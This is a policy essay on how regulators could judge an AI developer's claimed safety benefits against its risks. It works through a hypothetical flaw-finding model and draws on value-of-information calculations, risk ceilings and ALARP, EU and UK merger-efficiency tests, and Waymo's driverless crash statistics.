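Without the test, approval is worth 0.5 × 25 − 10, or 2.5. With the test, there is a 40% chance that the claim is true and passes, and a 5% chance that it is false and passes. A pass raises the probability that the claim is true to 0.40/0.45, or about 0.89, and a failure lowers it to about 0.18. Since the break-even point is 0.4, the decision-maker should approve after a pass and refuse after a failure. This policy is worth 0.40 × 25 − 0.45 × 10, or 5.5. The test adds 3.0, so it is worth running if its expense and the losses from delay total less than that.

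If the initial probability is 0.9, a failed test lowers it only to about 0.67. The decision-maker would approve anyway, so the test is worth nothing. The same calculation for other starting points gives these results:

| Initial probability that the claim is true | Value of deciding without the test | Value of deciding with the test | What the test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
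| 0.2 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |

The test is most valuable when the initial probability is exactly at the break-even point, and it has no value when that probability is below about 0.08 or above 0.75. At a probability of 0.2, the test helps the developer because the decision-maker would otherwise refuse. For this reason, a developer that believes its own claim should often want a test.

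A test that is free to run may still not be worth the delay. If rivals are about to release similar models, the flaw-finding model may prevent less harm after a six-month trial than it would today. If the starting probability is 0.5 and the risk is unchanged, the decision-maker should decide at once if waiting would reduce B by more than 30%, to below 17.5.

These figures assume that someone knows the test's error rates. That is reasonable for a well-designed drug trial, but much less so for a test of whether a rival will copy a safety technique. Without an estimate of the error rates, a decision-maker can't determine the test's value.

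### Why a bare claim adds no information

Suppose the developer says that its model will help defenders but offers no test. If the developer would say the same about a model that didn't help, the statement should not change anyone's mind.

This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability using evidence. It multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the ratio of the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true to the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. For the test above, the ratio is 0.8/0.1, or 8, so a pass turns even odds into odds of 8 to 1. If every developer claims a safety benefit whether or not it has one, the ratio for the claim is 1 and the odds don't change. This can happen even if developers are sincere, because an executive's belief that a model helps is evidence only if executives whose models don't help are less likely to believe the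 same of theirs.

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) analyses a company that pays for research to persuade an evaluator to approve its product. The company gains the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad, while the evaluator gains from a good product and loses from a bad one. If the company can make a single take-it-or-leave-it request, it stops its research as soon as the evaluator is indifferent between approving and refusing. In the flaw-finding example, the decision-maker is indifferent at a probability of 0.4. If the decision-maker already put the probability at 0.5, the developer would do no research.

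An evaluator that can wait for more evidence benefits from requiring a higher probability that a product is good before approving it. But because the evaluator doesn't pay for the research, it tends to ask for too much evidence, and the company abandons products that further work might have shown to be good. Henry and Ottaviani find that both sides gain if the evaluator commits in advance to a somewhat more lenient standard. Before a developer starts collecting evidence, a regulator should therefore announce how much it will require.

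They also conclude that when research is costly enough, or delay does enough damage, society can do better by letting the company decide when to stop its research and apply for approval. This counts against strict regulation, but they include the company's profits in social welfare. A decision-maker concerned only with safety would leave those profits out, which weakens the case for leniency, though a strict standard could still discourage useful research.

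The cost of a test can discourage false claims. Bates and colleagues give the example of a clinical trial that costs $10 million and approves 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective expects to lose $5 million by running the trial, so it has no financial reason to run it. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to make $40 million. If companies then tested 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, about 56% of the approved drugs would be ineffective, even though the statistical test is the same.

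Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, derives a general rule for keeping out companies with bad products. The regulator sets the chance of approving a bad product equal to the cost of the trial divided by the company's gain from approval. He estimates this chance at about 15% for an average Phase III trial of a new drug, but it would have to be far lower for a very profitable product. Bates and colleagues find that some American approval procedures may be open to exploitation for this reason.

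Suppose it costs the developer of the flaw-finding model $20 million to test its claim, and approval is worth $2 billion. If the test passes 10% of false claims, a developer that knows its claim is false can spend $20 million for an approval worth $200 million in expectation. To deter such developers, the test would have to pass fewer than 1% of false claims. Otherwise, they would apply in large numbers, and the initial probability of 0.5 would no longer be realistic. If there were 20 false claims for every true one, that probability would be about 0.05, and the decision-maker should refuse even the claims that passed the test.

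When a test is expensive and hard to pass by luck, a developer's willingness to take it suggests that the developer expects to pass. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) shows how a regulator can use a company's decision to pay for a trial as evidence of what the company privately believes. California's SB 53 has no rule against overstating safety benefits. Such a rule could have a similar effect by making exaggeration more expensive.

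A regulator can also let a company earn more when its evidence is stronger. Bates and colleagues propose licences that cap a company's earnings according to its trial result, with the caps set so that a company with a useless product can never expect to profit. After a $10 million trial, for example, a regulator could allow earnings of up to $100 million for a result that a useless product would achieve one time in ten, or up to $1 billion for a result it would achieve one time in a hundred. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) similarly describes the regulator's choice as how widely a company may market its treatment. The equivalent for an AI model would be access for a few vetted customers on moderate evidence and general release on strong evidence, which is close to conditional approval.

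Models of this kind have some empirical support. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) checks its model against public data on drug approvals. But drug companies apply to a regulator that can refuse them, whereas most AI developers approve their own releases. A chief executive who wants to launch an AI system has little reason to set a test that would deter the company from seeking approval.

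### Irreversible harm and learning

The break-even rule treats approval as a single decision, but a decision-maker may be able to learn from a deployment and then revise the decision. Whether this favours early release depends on how people learn about the harm and whether they can undo it.

Acemoglu and Lensman favour caution. In their model, industries can switch to a more productive technology that may turn out to be disastrous, and if it does, some can't switch back. They give the example of schools that come to depend on language models and can't give them up even after learning that the models harm their students. Society should adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up later, because a disaster seems less likely the longer none occurs. This holds even for a risk-neutral planner. They also find that a faster-improving technology can call for slower adoption, because the damage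 it could do grows with its abilities.

In their model, the information arrives over time regardless of how much people use the technology. Gans points out that this assumption favours delay. If people can discover the harms only by using AI, they learn nothing by waiting.

Suppose that a model produces a benefit of 10 per period, but there is a 35% chance that it also causes damage of 30 per period. The expected value of using it for one period is 10 − 0.35 × 30, or −0.5, so it fails a simple cost-benefit test. Now add a second period, which counts for 90% as much as the first. Following Gans, assume that full use reveals whether the model is harmful and that the developer can then withdraw it. There is a 65% chance that the model is harmless and stays in use, which adds 0.9 × 0.65 × 10, or 5.85. The total is now 5.35, so release is worthwhile because the developer learns from the first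 period whether to keep the model in use.

If nobody can reverse the release, releasing the AI model to everyone has an expected value of −0.95 over the two periods, since people have to live with any damage that occurs. But a limited release can be better than either a full release or none. In Gans's model, the chance of detecting a harm equals the share of full use that the planner allows. Releasing the AI model to just under half of its potential users, and expanding only if no harm appears, is worth about 0.9 in this example.

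A developer that claims learning from deployment as a safety benefit should show that it can withdraw the system and that use will reveal the harm soon enough to matter. Gans is mainly concerned with familiar harms such as misinformation and cybersecurity threats, many of which would show up fairly quickly, but a rare catastrophe might not. If a model has a 2% chance per year of enabling one, there is a 98% chance that the first year will pass without one, so a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the model is safe.

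Laboratory tests can show whether the flaw-finding model finds flaws, but the benefit also depends on whether customers repair them, which can be observed only in real use. If they don't, the developer can withdraw access, but it can't take back what attackers have already learned, so the release is only partly reversible.

### Risk ceilings

Under the break-even rule, a large enough benefit can justify any risk. If the flaw-finding model might prevent losses of 1,000 rather than 25, the break-even probability is only 1%, so a decision-maker who thought the claim almost certainly false could still approve a 2% chance of disaster.

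A ceiling prevents this by setting a level of risk that no benefit can justify exceeding. Many industries use two limits. In British nuclear regulation, according to Koessler and colleagues, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk as far as reasonably practicable. If a regulator set a ceiling of 1% for the loss in the flaw-finding example, it would refuse the model even if the developer proved its benefit beyond doubt.

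The main advantage of a ceiling is that the regulator fixes it in advance, so a developer gains nothing from an optimistic forecast of the benefits. The regulator still considers benefits when setting the ceiling, because society may accept more risk from a useful technology than from a useless one. A developer can also still underestimate the risk, and Koessler and colleagues warn that thresholds increase the incentive to do so.

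Koessler and colleagues don't want a strict ceiling for AI yet because they think estimates of AI risk are too poor for a threshold to settle a decision by itself. They recommend using thresholds as one consideration among several, and mainly to help decide which capabilities should trigger extra safeguards. Their concern is sensible, but poor risk estimates are at least as much of a problem for the break-even rule, which also needs an estimate of the benefit.

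A ceiling on the risk a model adds can also make people less safe if it ignores the risk the model removes. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a catastrophic attack this year, and a new model would reduce this to 1% by helping defenders but add a separate 2% chance by helping attackers. The total would fall to about 3%, but a 1% ceiling on added risk would block the model. A regulator could avoid this by applying the ceiling to the net change in the chance of that catastrophe. The developer would still have to prove the reduction, and it couldn't use a fall in minor thefts to justify a higher chance of mass death.

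### Gross disproportion

Britain requires risks below the ceiling to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a rule that originated in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act of 1974. According to Koessler and colleagues, an organisation can usually stop reducing a risk only when the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the improvement.

The British rule is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose the developer of the flaw-finding model could vet its customers at a cost of 3, and that vetting would reduce the expected harm from 10 to 8. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not justify vetting, because it costs 3 and saves only 2. Under the British rule, the developer would probably have to vet customers anyway, since a cost one and a half times the gain is hardly grossly disproportionate. If vetting cost 40, or twenty times the gain, the developer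 would have a much better case for refusing.

The British rule also limits what a claimed benefit can justify. Under the break-even rule, a developer can be approved without vetting its customers if its model prevents more harm than it causes. The British rule requires the developer to consider whether it could provide nearly the same benefit with less risk. If vetted defenders would do most of the patching, the benefit to defenders is a poor reason for selling the model to everyone else.

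Koessler and colleagues note that critics find the rule vague and think it can encourage excessive caution and stifle innovation. The vagueness is a particular problem when the company making the judgement also pays for the safeguards, as an AI developer would.

Catastrophic risks make the rule even harder to apply. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* observes that if a deployment has even a negligible chance of ending human civilisation, the severity appears to be infinite. It suggests that ALARP helps by letting the organisation stop once further measures would be grossly disproportionate. But if the harm is infinite, so is the value of any reduction in its probability, and no finite cost can be disproportionate. The developer would have to keep spending forever or never deploy. To use the rule, a regulator has to either put a finite value on the worst outcomes or set a limit on their risk and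 apply gross disproportion only below that limit.

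## The tests a claimed benefit should pass

Competition authorities can block a merger that would weaken competition. The companies may reply that the merger will bring efficiencies, such as lower costs or more research, that outweigh the lost competition. This kind of review, called merger control, has the most developed rules for weighing a claimed benefit against a harm. Merger law doesn't govern the release of AI models, so applying its tests to them is an analogy, and in some respects a poor one.

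The European Commission is now revising these rules. Its draft *Guidelines on the assessment of mergers under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2026), published on 30 April, would replace guidelines from 2004 and 2008. At the start of December the Commission had not yet adopted a final text. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, told the European Parliament that the Commission would adopt it before the end of the year and probably within days, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas "afina" la versión final de las normas que buscan impulsar campeones* (2026). Gleiss Lutz's *Draft of the New EU Merger Guidelines* notes that officials may already use the draft's approach in suitable cases.

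Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) also reviewed its approach in 2026, and *Merger efficiencies* contains its revised guidance. *Efficiencies in merger control* (García Pabón, 2025), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, compares how different authorities treat efficiency claims.

### How merger control treats claimed benefits

Under the older European guidelines, companies usually argued about efficiencies late in the process, as a defence against harms the Commission had already identified. The draft guidelines instead invite them to present a "theory of benefit" early on, alongside the Commission's "theory of harm". A theory of benefit explains how the merger would produce particular efficiencies, how customers would gain from them, and why the gain would last long enough to offset the harm. Wolters Kluwer's commentary, *Efficiencies in the Draft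 EU Merger Guidelines*, explains that the Commission would then assess both theories together.

The draft divides the burden of proof. The Commission has to show that the merger would harm competition, and the companies have to prove the efficiencies, because they usually hold the relevant facts.

It also separates direct efficiencies from dynamic ones. A direct efficiency comes straight from combining the two businesses, such as lower unit costs from sharing a factory. A dynamic efficiency makes the merged company more able or willing to invest and innovate. These categories roughly match static and dynamic safety benefits. Repairs made with the flaw-finding model are like direct efficiencies, while the research that its revenue might fund is like a dynamic one. The same feature of a merger can produce both, since greater size may lower both today's production costs and the cost of the next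 research project.

Companies rarely win merger cases with efficiency arguments. The European Commission has long had the power to clear a merger because its efficiencies outweigh an identified harm, but it "has never done so", according to Cleary Gottlieb's *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines*. Copenhagen Economics (2026) makes the slightly weaker claim that efficiencies have rarely been decisive. García Pabón finds that most countries' rules allow for efficiencies, but that efficiencies are almost never the main reason for a decision.

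This record could mean that the tests are too strict or that most of the claims are weak. García Pabón reports that efficiencies from mergers that substantially reduce competition have often turned out to be small, short-lived or non-existent. Academic studies also find that efficiencies tend not to appear in highly concentrated markets, where they would matter most to a decision. But companies whose mergers harm nobody don't need to prove efficiencies, so the claims authorities examine closely come from the more harmful deals. A similar selection probably occurs in AI, since developers with strong safety cases don't need to claim a benefit.

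### Verifiability

A claimed efficiency is verifiable if the authority can check it against evidence. The Commission's draft gives the most weight to documents the companies wrote in the ordinary course of business, or that independent experts produced before negotiations began. Someone who forecasts costs to run a factory has less reason to exaggerate than someone who forecasts them to win approval. The CMA also looks at board papers, research budgets, integration plans and the companies' record of achieving similar benefits in earlier mergers. It accepts analysis that a company commissions for the case, but considers whether other evidence supports it.

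Under the draft, companies should quantify efficiencies "where reasonably possible", and otherwise describe their nature and establish their approximate size. The CMA says precise figures are unnecessary and often impossible. Under either approach, a claim fails if companies can describe how a saving might happen but have no evidence that it will.

An AI developer could meet this test with documents written before it applied for approval. For the flaw-finding model, these might include a forecast of how many flaws customers would repair, a budget for helping the people who write the patches, and results from an earlier model. If the board papers discussed only revenue, the decision-maker would have reason to doubt a safety claim that appeared later.

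The developer's static claim is partly verifiable. Its logs record how many possible flaws the model reported, and outsiders can check which software received patches. The developer would have to estimate how many attacks the patches prevented, because nobody can observe those directly. Its claim about safety research is much weaker, because it has not committed any share of the revenue and has no plan that anyone could check. An approved budget and a list of projects would make the spending verifiable, but the decision-maker would still need evidence that the research was likely to reduce harm.

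### Additionality

In merger control, an efficiency counts only if it depends on the merger. The companies have to show that they could not achieve something similar through a realistic arrangement that harms competition less, such as a licence or a joint research project. Under the draft, "mere hypothetical possibilities" don't count as alternatives, but companies can't dismiss an alternative simply because merging would be more profitable.

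Companies often find this hard to prove. ERT (2026), an industry group that wants the Commission to change its approach, calls the test "demanding" because companies must show that no less harmful alternative exists. The CMA considers whether an alternative would be feasible, commercially rational, and able to produce benefits on the same scale. A company can help its case by showing that it has already tried another arrangement without success.

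A claimed benefit of deploying an AI system passes the test of additionality if it would not have arisen without the deployment. The decision-maker should first ask what defenders would have achieved with the tools they already have. If the flaw-finding model found 100 flaws in a month, and defenders would have found 80 of them in that month without it, only 20 count towards the benefit.

The decision-maker should also ask whether a safer form of deployment would achieve nearly as much. The developer could sell the model only to vetted defenders, or it could run the model on widely used software and send the results to the people responsible for repairs. It would earn less either way, but under the merger rule, lower earnings alone would not rule these options out. The developer would have a better argument if vetted sales could not cover the cost of running the model, and its accounts would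 be the evidence.

In the earlier figures, selling the model to everyone prevents losses of 25 and adds expected harm of 10, while selling only to vetted customers adds expected harm of 8. Suppose selling only to vetted customers would prevent losses of 24. Selling to everyone else then prevents only 1 more in losses and adds 2 more in expected harm, so the wider release makes people less safe than the vetted one, even though its total benefit is much larger than its total harm.

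The test could also favour the wider release. If small hospitals could not pass the vetting, release to vetted customers might prevent losses of only 20. Opening access to everyone would then prevent another 5 in losses for the same extra harm of 2. The test requires a developer to justify each increase in access in this way.

### Likelihood and timing

The CMA judges whether an efficiency is likely by looking at whether the merged company would have the ability and incentive to deliver it. A company may lack the ability because of technical obstacles, missing expertise or dependence on someone else. It may lack the incentive if delivering the benefit would be expensive or conflict with short-term profit targets.

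The flaw-finding developer can report flaws, but other people, who may already be overstretched, must write and install the patches. The developer also has little incentive to help them, since customers pay for access whether or not the flaws are repaired. It would have more incentive if customers paid for each repaired flaw, or if it had promised to pay for some of the repairs.

Competition authorities also consider when a claimed benefit will arrive. Under the Commission's draft, direct efficiencies should in principle occur without delay, and dynamic efficiencies shortly after the merger closes. Customers may benefit from dynamic efficiencies later if the companies can still show that the benefits will be large enough. The CMA accepts that better research may take several years to produce benefits, but it gives less weight to gains further in the future.

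A benefit that depends on several uncertain steps can be much less likely than it sounds. When an innovation's outcome is uncertain, the draft requires companies to show that the innovation will probably succeed and that customers will probably benefit if it does. Suppose the flaw-finding developer's safety research has a 60% chance of producing a useful technique, and rivals have a 60% chance of adopting it if it exists. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of both is only 36%.

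Like the developer who promises research, telecoms companies have long argued that mergers would let them invest more in their networks. But a company with more money can spend it on other things. BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, examined past cases and concluded that consolidation was unlikely to bring more investment or innovation, according to Telecompaper's *Berec report finds EU telco consolidation unlikely to boost investment*.

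The Commission's draft recognises access to finance as a source of dynamic efficiencies when a company is short of money for investment. If the flaw-finding developer could already afford the safety research, the research would not depend on the new revenue. Similarly, an economic study that the Commission published in August 2026 found that the prospect of higher profits from greater market power is not in itself a sound basis for claiming that a merger will increase innovation, according to Legal 500's *EU And UK Merger Control Trends Point To Greater Flexibility, Continued Scrutiny* (2026).

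Harm may also come before the benefit, for example if attackers use the flaw-finding model before defenders have installed the patches. When a merger would do harm at first and good later, the CMA considers whether remedies could deal with the harm for as long as it lasts. An AI developer could give defenders access several months before other customers, which would leave attackers fewer unpatched flaws to find.

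### Size

Companies also have to show that a merger's benefits are large enough to at least offset its harm. The draft warns that modest cost savings are unlikely to be enough when the merging companies are close competitors, because the loss of competition between them would be too great.

The August study, by the consultancy Oxera and three academic economists, drew on more than 450 publications. It recommends a sliding scale, under which companies need stronger evidence of benefits when the expected harm is larger. The break-even rule has the same effect. If the flaw-finding model's expected harm doubled from 10 to 20, the required probability that the developer's claim is true would also double, from 40% to 80%.

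The Commission's draft also requires the benefit to last. The flaw-finding developer could fail this test if its model mainly clears out old flaws that had built up over many years. Suppose the model prevents losses of 25 in its first year and 5 in each later year, while attackers' use of it adds losses of 10 every year. The total net benefit is 15 after one year, zero after four years, and negative after that. A developer that reported only the first year would appear to pass the test.

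Attackers might instead do most of their damage in the first few months, while many flaws are unpatched, and the repaired software might then remain safer for a decade. The decision-maker should choose a period long enough to include the main benefits and harms, and should choose it before seeing which period favours the developer.

### Reaching the people harmed

A merged company may keep any savings as profit. The CMA therefore looks at how much competition would remain after the merger, since a company with strong rivals has more reason to pass savings on to its customers. Claims often fail at this stage because the mergers that most need a defence are those that leave the least competition.

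The Commission's draft goes further and requires the benefits to reach substantially the same customers the merger would harm. Benefits in other markets, or to society as a whole, count only as far as those customers share in them, and the customers must receive full compensation. This part of the draft seems likely to survive, because newmoney's *Η ΕΕ αλλάζει τους κανόνες των συγχωνεύσεων*, citing Bloomberg, reported before adoption that companies would still have to prove that benefits reached the customers who would otherwise lose out.

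British law is more flexible. The CMA can consider lower prices, higher quality, greater choice or more innovation from a merger in any British market, but only when deciding whether to open an in-depth investigation and which remedies to require, not when judging whether the merger harms competition.

The choice between these approaches would matter a great deal for the flaw-finding model. Large companies have security teams that can install patches quickly, and many small hospitals do not. Suppose the effects fall as follows:

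| Group | Losses prevented | Expected harm added | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 22 | 3 | +19 |
| Small hospitals | 3 | 7 | −4 |
| Total | 25 | 10 | +15 |

Under the British approach to wider benefits, the developer could cite the total of +15. Under the Commission's draft, the developer would fail the test because the hospitals end up worse off. It could try to pass by paying for security staff at the hospitals or by delaying general release until the hospitals had installed the most urgent patches.

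The developer has one good argument that the hospitals benefit more than they seem to. Many organisations use the same underlying software, so a flaw that a bank finds and reports may lead to a patch that also protects a hospital. This benefit would count even under the Commission's stricter rule, provided the hospital installs the patch.

Requiring every individual to benefit would block almost any deployment, since someone will nearly always be worse off by chance. But it's reasonable to refuse a release that exposes an identifiable group to much more serious harm, particularly if the group had no say in the decision. The developer should therefore report the effects on each main group as well as the total effect.

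### Whether harms and benefits face the same standard

Under the Commission's draft, merging companies must meet "the same evidentiary standard" for benefits as the Commission must meet for harms. Wolters Kluwer's commentary supports the principle but argues that several of the detailed rules contradict it.

Companies proposing a merger have to quantify its benefits or at least establish how large they are, while the Commission doesn't always have to quantify the harm to consumers. Companies also have to show that the benefits will arrive promptly, and the Commission faces no similar requirement when it identifies a harm. To prove that an efficiency depends on the merger, companies must in effect prove that no realistic alternative exists. The Commission has much more freedom in deciding what the market would look like without the merger.

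The treatment of innovation is the clearest example. The draft counts a loss of rivalry in research as a present harm, even if nobody can say which future product customers will lose. But a company that claims its merger will increase innovation has to show that the investment is likely to succeed and that customers will probably benefit. The commentary argues that if rivalry in research has value before anyone knows its results, then a greater ability to do research should too.

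Others think the draft is reasonable. Compass Lexecon (2026), an economic consultancy, calls the draft's method of balancing harms and benefits "pragmatic" and consistent with how authorities already assess mergers. Barbini and Renié (2026), writing on behalf of European consumer organisations in *Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation*, argue that mergers have on average reduced innovation and widened the gap between prices and costs. If they are right, a decision-maker should start out more doubtful about claims that a merger will increase innovation, but that is no reason to apply a different standard to the evidence.

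At the other extreme, Wolters Kluwer's *Theory of Benefit or Theory of Burden?* proposes that the Commission presume dynamic benefits when companies in highly innovative industries combine complementary assets. The Commission would then have to rebut that presumption. BEREC's findings and the OECD's evidence count against this proposal because they suggest that promised benefits often don't appear.

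Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the burden of proof with the standard of proof. Companies can have the burden of proving benefits even if claims of benefit and harm require equally strong evidence. The commentary also objects to placing the burden on companies, because they hold much of the evidence about harm too. They do, but they have little reason to volunteer it and strong reason to produce evidence of benefits.

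The complaint about innovation is harder to answer, but the CMA has a sensible solution. When the results of research are uncertain, it may consider whether the merger is likely to give companies more ability or incentive to innovate.

An AI regulator could adopt the same rule for dynamic safety benefits. If it counts a faster race between developers as a harm without having to identify the accident the race would cause, it should also count a real increase in safety research without requiring the developer to predict a discovery. The developer would still have to show that the increase was real, for example by proving that it had hired researchers it could not otherwise have afforded. The regulator would have to show that the release was likely to speed up the race.

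### One counterfactual for risk and benefit

A developer may argue that its model adds little risk because rivals will soon release something similar. If so, defenders will soon have a similar tool anyway, and the developer's model adds less benefit too. The developer has to measure risk and benefit against the same account of what would happen if it didn't deploy the model.

Suppose that over its first year the flaw-finding model would prevent losses of 25 and add expected harm of 10, with both spread evenly over the year. A rival will release an equivalent model after three months whatever the developer does, and from then on the developer's model makes no difference to either amount. The results depend on whether the calculation takes the rival into account:

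| Where the calculation includes the rival | Expected harm added | Losses prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Both sides | 2.5 | 6.25 | 3.75 |
| Harm only | 2.5 | 25 | 22.5 |
| Benefit only | 10 | 6.25 | −3.75 |

If the rival will release its model after three months, the correct net benefit is 3.75. The developer makes the net benefit look six times as large by including the rival only when estimating harm. An opponent who includes the rival only when estimating benefits makes a useful release look harmful. Either mistake is easy to miss when different teams write the chapters on risk and benefit.

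Harm and benefit can shrink by different proportions under the same counterfactual. The rival might sell to anyone without filters and do nothing to help defenders. Its release would then create most of the risk but little of the benefit, and the developer could fairly say that its own version was better. But the developer would need evidence about the rival's plans, such as its terms of sale or its behaviour with earlier models, rather than a general belief that competitors are less responsible.

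The same rule applies when the alternative is a safer release by the same developer. In the additionality example, the developer can't measure the benefit of general access against no release and its risk against vetted access. That would set a benefit of 25 against an extra harm of 2, when the extra benefit over vetted access is 1.

A developer should also not take credit for undoing harm that its own release caused. Suppose defenders use the model to repair 100 flaws, 40 of which attackers could have found only with the same model. Without the release, those 40 would have remained unpatched and unexploited. Repairing them reduces the harm that the release adds, but it doesn't make anyone safer than they would have been without it. Similarly, merger authorities don't count cost savings that come from the merged company simply producing less, as García Pabón and the CMA explain, because the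 lower output is part of the harm.

### Where the analogy breaks

Merger control usually deals with harms such as higher prices or less choice, and the Commission must show that harm is more likely than not. That standard would not work for a small chance of catastrophe. If a regulator had to prove that the flaw-finding model would probably enable a disastrous attack, a 2% chance would never be enough, and the developer would not have to prove any benefit. The Oxera study's approach suits AI better because it multiplies the size of each possible outcome by its probability.

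Even that approach leaves out irreversibility. If a merger raises prices, customers lose money, and lower prices elsewhere can make up for the loss. Nobody can fully compensate a patient who dies because an attacker shut down a hospital. An AI regulator could still use the merger tests to decide whether a benefit is real, but it would also need a risk ceiling.

The starting assumption also differs. García Pabón explains that authorities generally assume mergers have some benefits for the companies, and intervene only when competition is likely to suffer substantially. Most mergers therefore go ahead without anyone proving a benefit. That is sensible when the typical merger does little damage, but regulators have much less experience to help them judge the typical advanced AI model. They can copy the tests for benefits without copying the assumption that a deal is harmless until the authority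 proves otherwise.

Another difference is that the victims of an AI-assisted attack are much harder to identify in advance than the people a merger harms. Those people are usually customers in a market that the authority has defined, so it can study their purchases and ask what they value. The victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have heard of the developer, so a regulator would have to start with the possible attacks and work out who would be exposed to them.

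Finally, merger authorities can often use money as a common measure. They can compare a price increase with a cost saving, or ask customers how much they would pay for better quality. Even so, the Commission's draft describes some effects as "incommensurable". AI safety has no settled common measure. Comparing 1,000 repaired flaws with a 2% chance of an attack on a power grid requires estimating how many of those flaws attackers would have used and how much damage those attacks would have done.

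## Measuring benefits that appear soon after release

Road safety has a common measure, unlike AI safety as a whole. Researchers can count the crashes that self-driving cars have, estimate how many human drivers would have had over the same distance, and subtract the first number from the second. Automated driving is therefore the best example of how an evaluator can verify a static safety benefit. Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, whose robotaxis carry paying passengers in American cities without a human driver.

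### What to count

The evaluator has to pick an outcome, such as crashes that injure someone. A comparison group then supplies the rate of that outcome without the system, and an exposure measure, such as miles driven, puts the two rates on the same footing. If the comparison group has c crashes per million miles and the system has d, then over M million miles the number of crashes avoided is

M × (c − d).

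According to Waymo, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Multiplying the difference by 271.3 gives 841, the number of injury crashes Waymo says its cars avoided. In a post that September, Waymo (2026) assumed that each of these crashes would have hurt at least one person and used that to estimate the number of injuries prevented.

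The subtraction already accounts for much of the harm the cars add, because the 0.67 includes crashes whether or not the Waymo car was at fault. But it leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, such as when a stopped robotaxi makes another driver swerve into a wall. Waymo says it excludes these because police records also omit human-driven cars that weren't touched, so counting such crashes only for Waymo would bias the comparison. That is fair when comparing rates, but a full account of the benefit would need a separate estimate of this harm.

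### The distance needed to show a low death rate

Deaths matter most, but they are rare. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, worked out how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. The simplest case is a test in which nobody dies. If the chance of a death in any one mile is F, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below F, the evaluator needs enough miles that a car with a rate of F would have only a 5% chance of getting through them without a death:

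(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F).

Since ln(0.05) is about −3.0, and ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F when F is tiny, the distance is about 3.0/F. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, which gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

A single death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are better than human drivers by a particular margin takes much longer. If human drivers have a rate of c and the cars have a lower rate of d, the distance is

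n = d × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (c − d))².

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the cars safer to 5%, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Because the difference between the rates is squared, halving it makes the required distance roughly four times as long. Kalra and Paddock give these results for three outcomes:

| What the driving has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
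|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, concluded that developers of self-driving cars could not prove a low death rate by test-driving before release. Its figures are also somewhat optimistic, because they treat the death rate for human drivers as known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because car design improved.

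Waymo's cars have now driven almost 275 million miles and been involved in a fatal crash. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, from an Arizona news site, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them and drove off. The evaluator has to count this death even if the Waymo car did nothing wrong, because the human rate also includes deaths involving blameless drivers. At the 2013 national rate, ordinary driving over Waymo's distance would produce about three deaths. A fleet that was no safer than average would have one death or none about a fifth of the time. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* also says that Waymo still has too few miles to report on fatal crashes alone.

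An evaluator can use injury crashes as a surrogate measure, meaning an early sign that stands in for deaths. This is reasonable if the same kinds of crash cause both injuries and deaths. It would fail if the cars avoided many small collisions but had a rare fault that killed people at high speed.

Evidence from before release also affects how much evaluators can conclude from the miles driven afterward. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list objects that Kalra and Paddock treat the distance driven as the only thing known about a car, although no company would build one without first gathering other reasons to trust it. Suppose a car's death rate is either one-tenth or three times that of human drivers. After 100 million miles without a death, an evaluator who started with even odds can be about 96% sure of the lower rate, while one who initially gave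 it a 10% chance can be only about 72% sure. The contributor accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove either way.

### Waymo's crash record

The evidence on injuries is much better. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving. The study is peer-reviewed, though Waymo produced it. It found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

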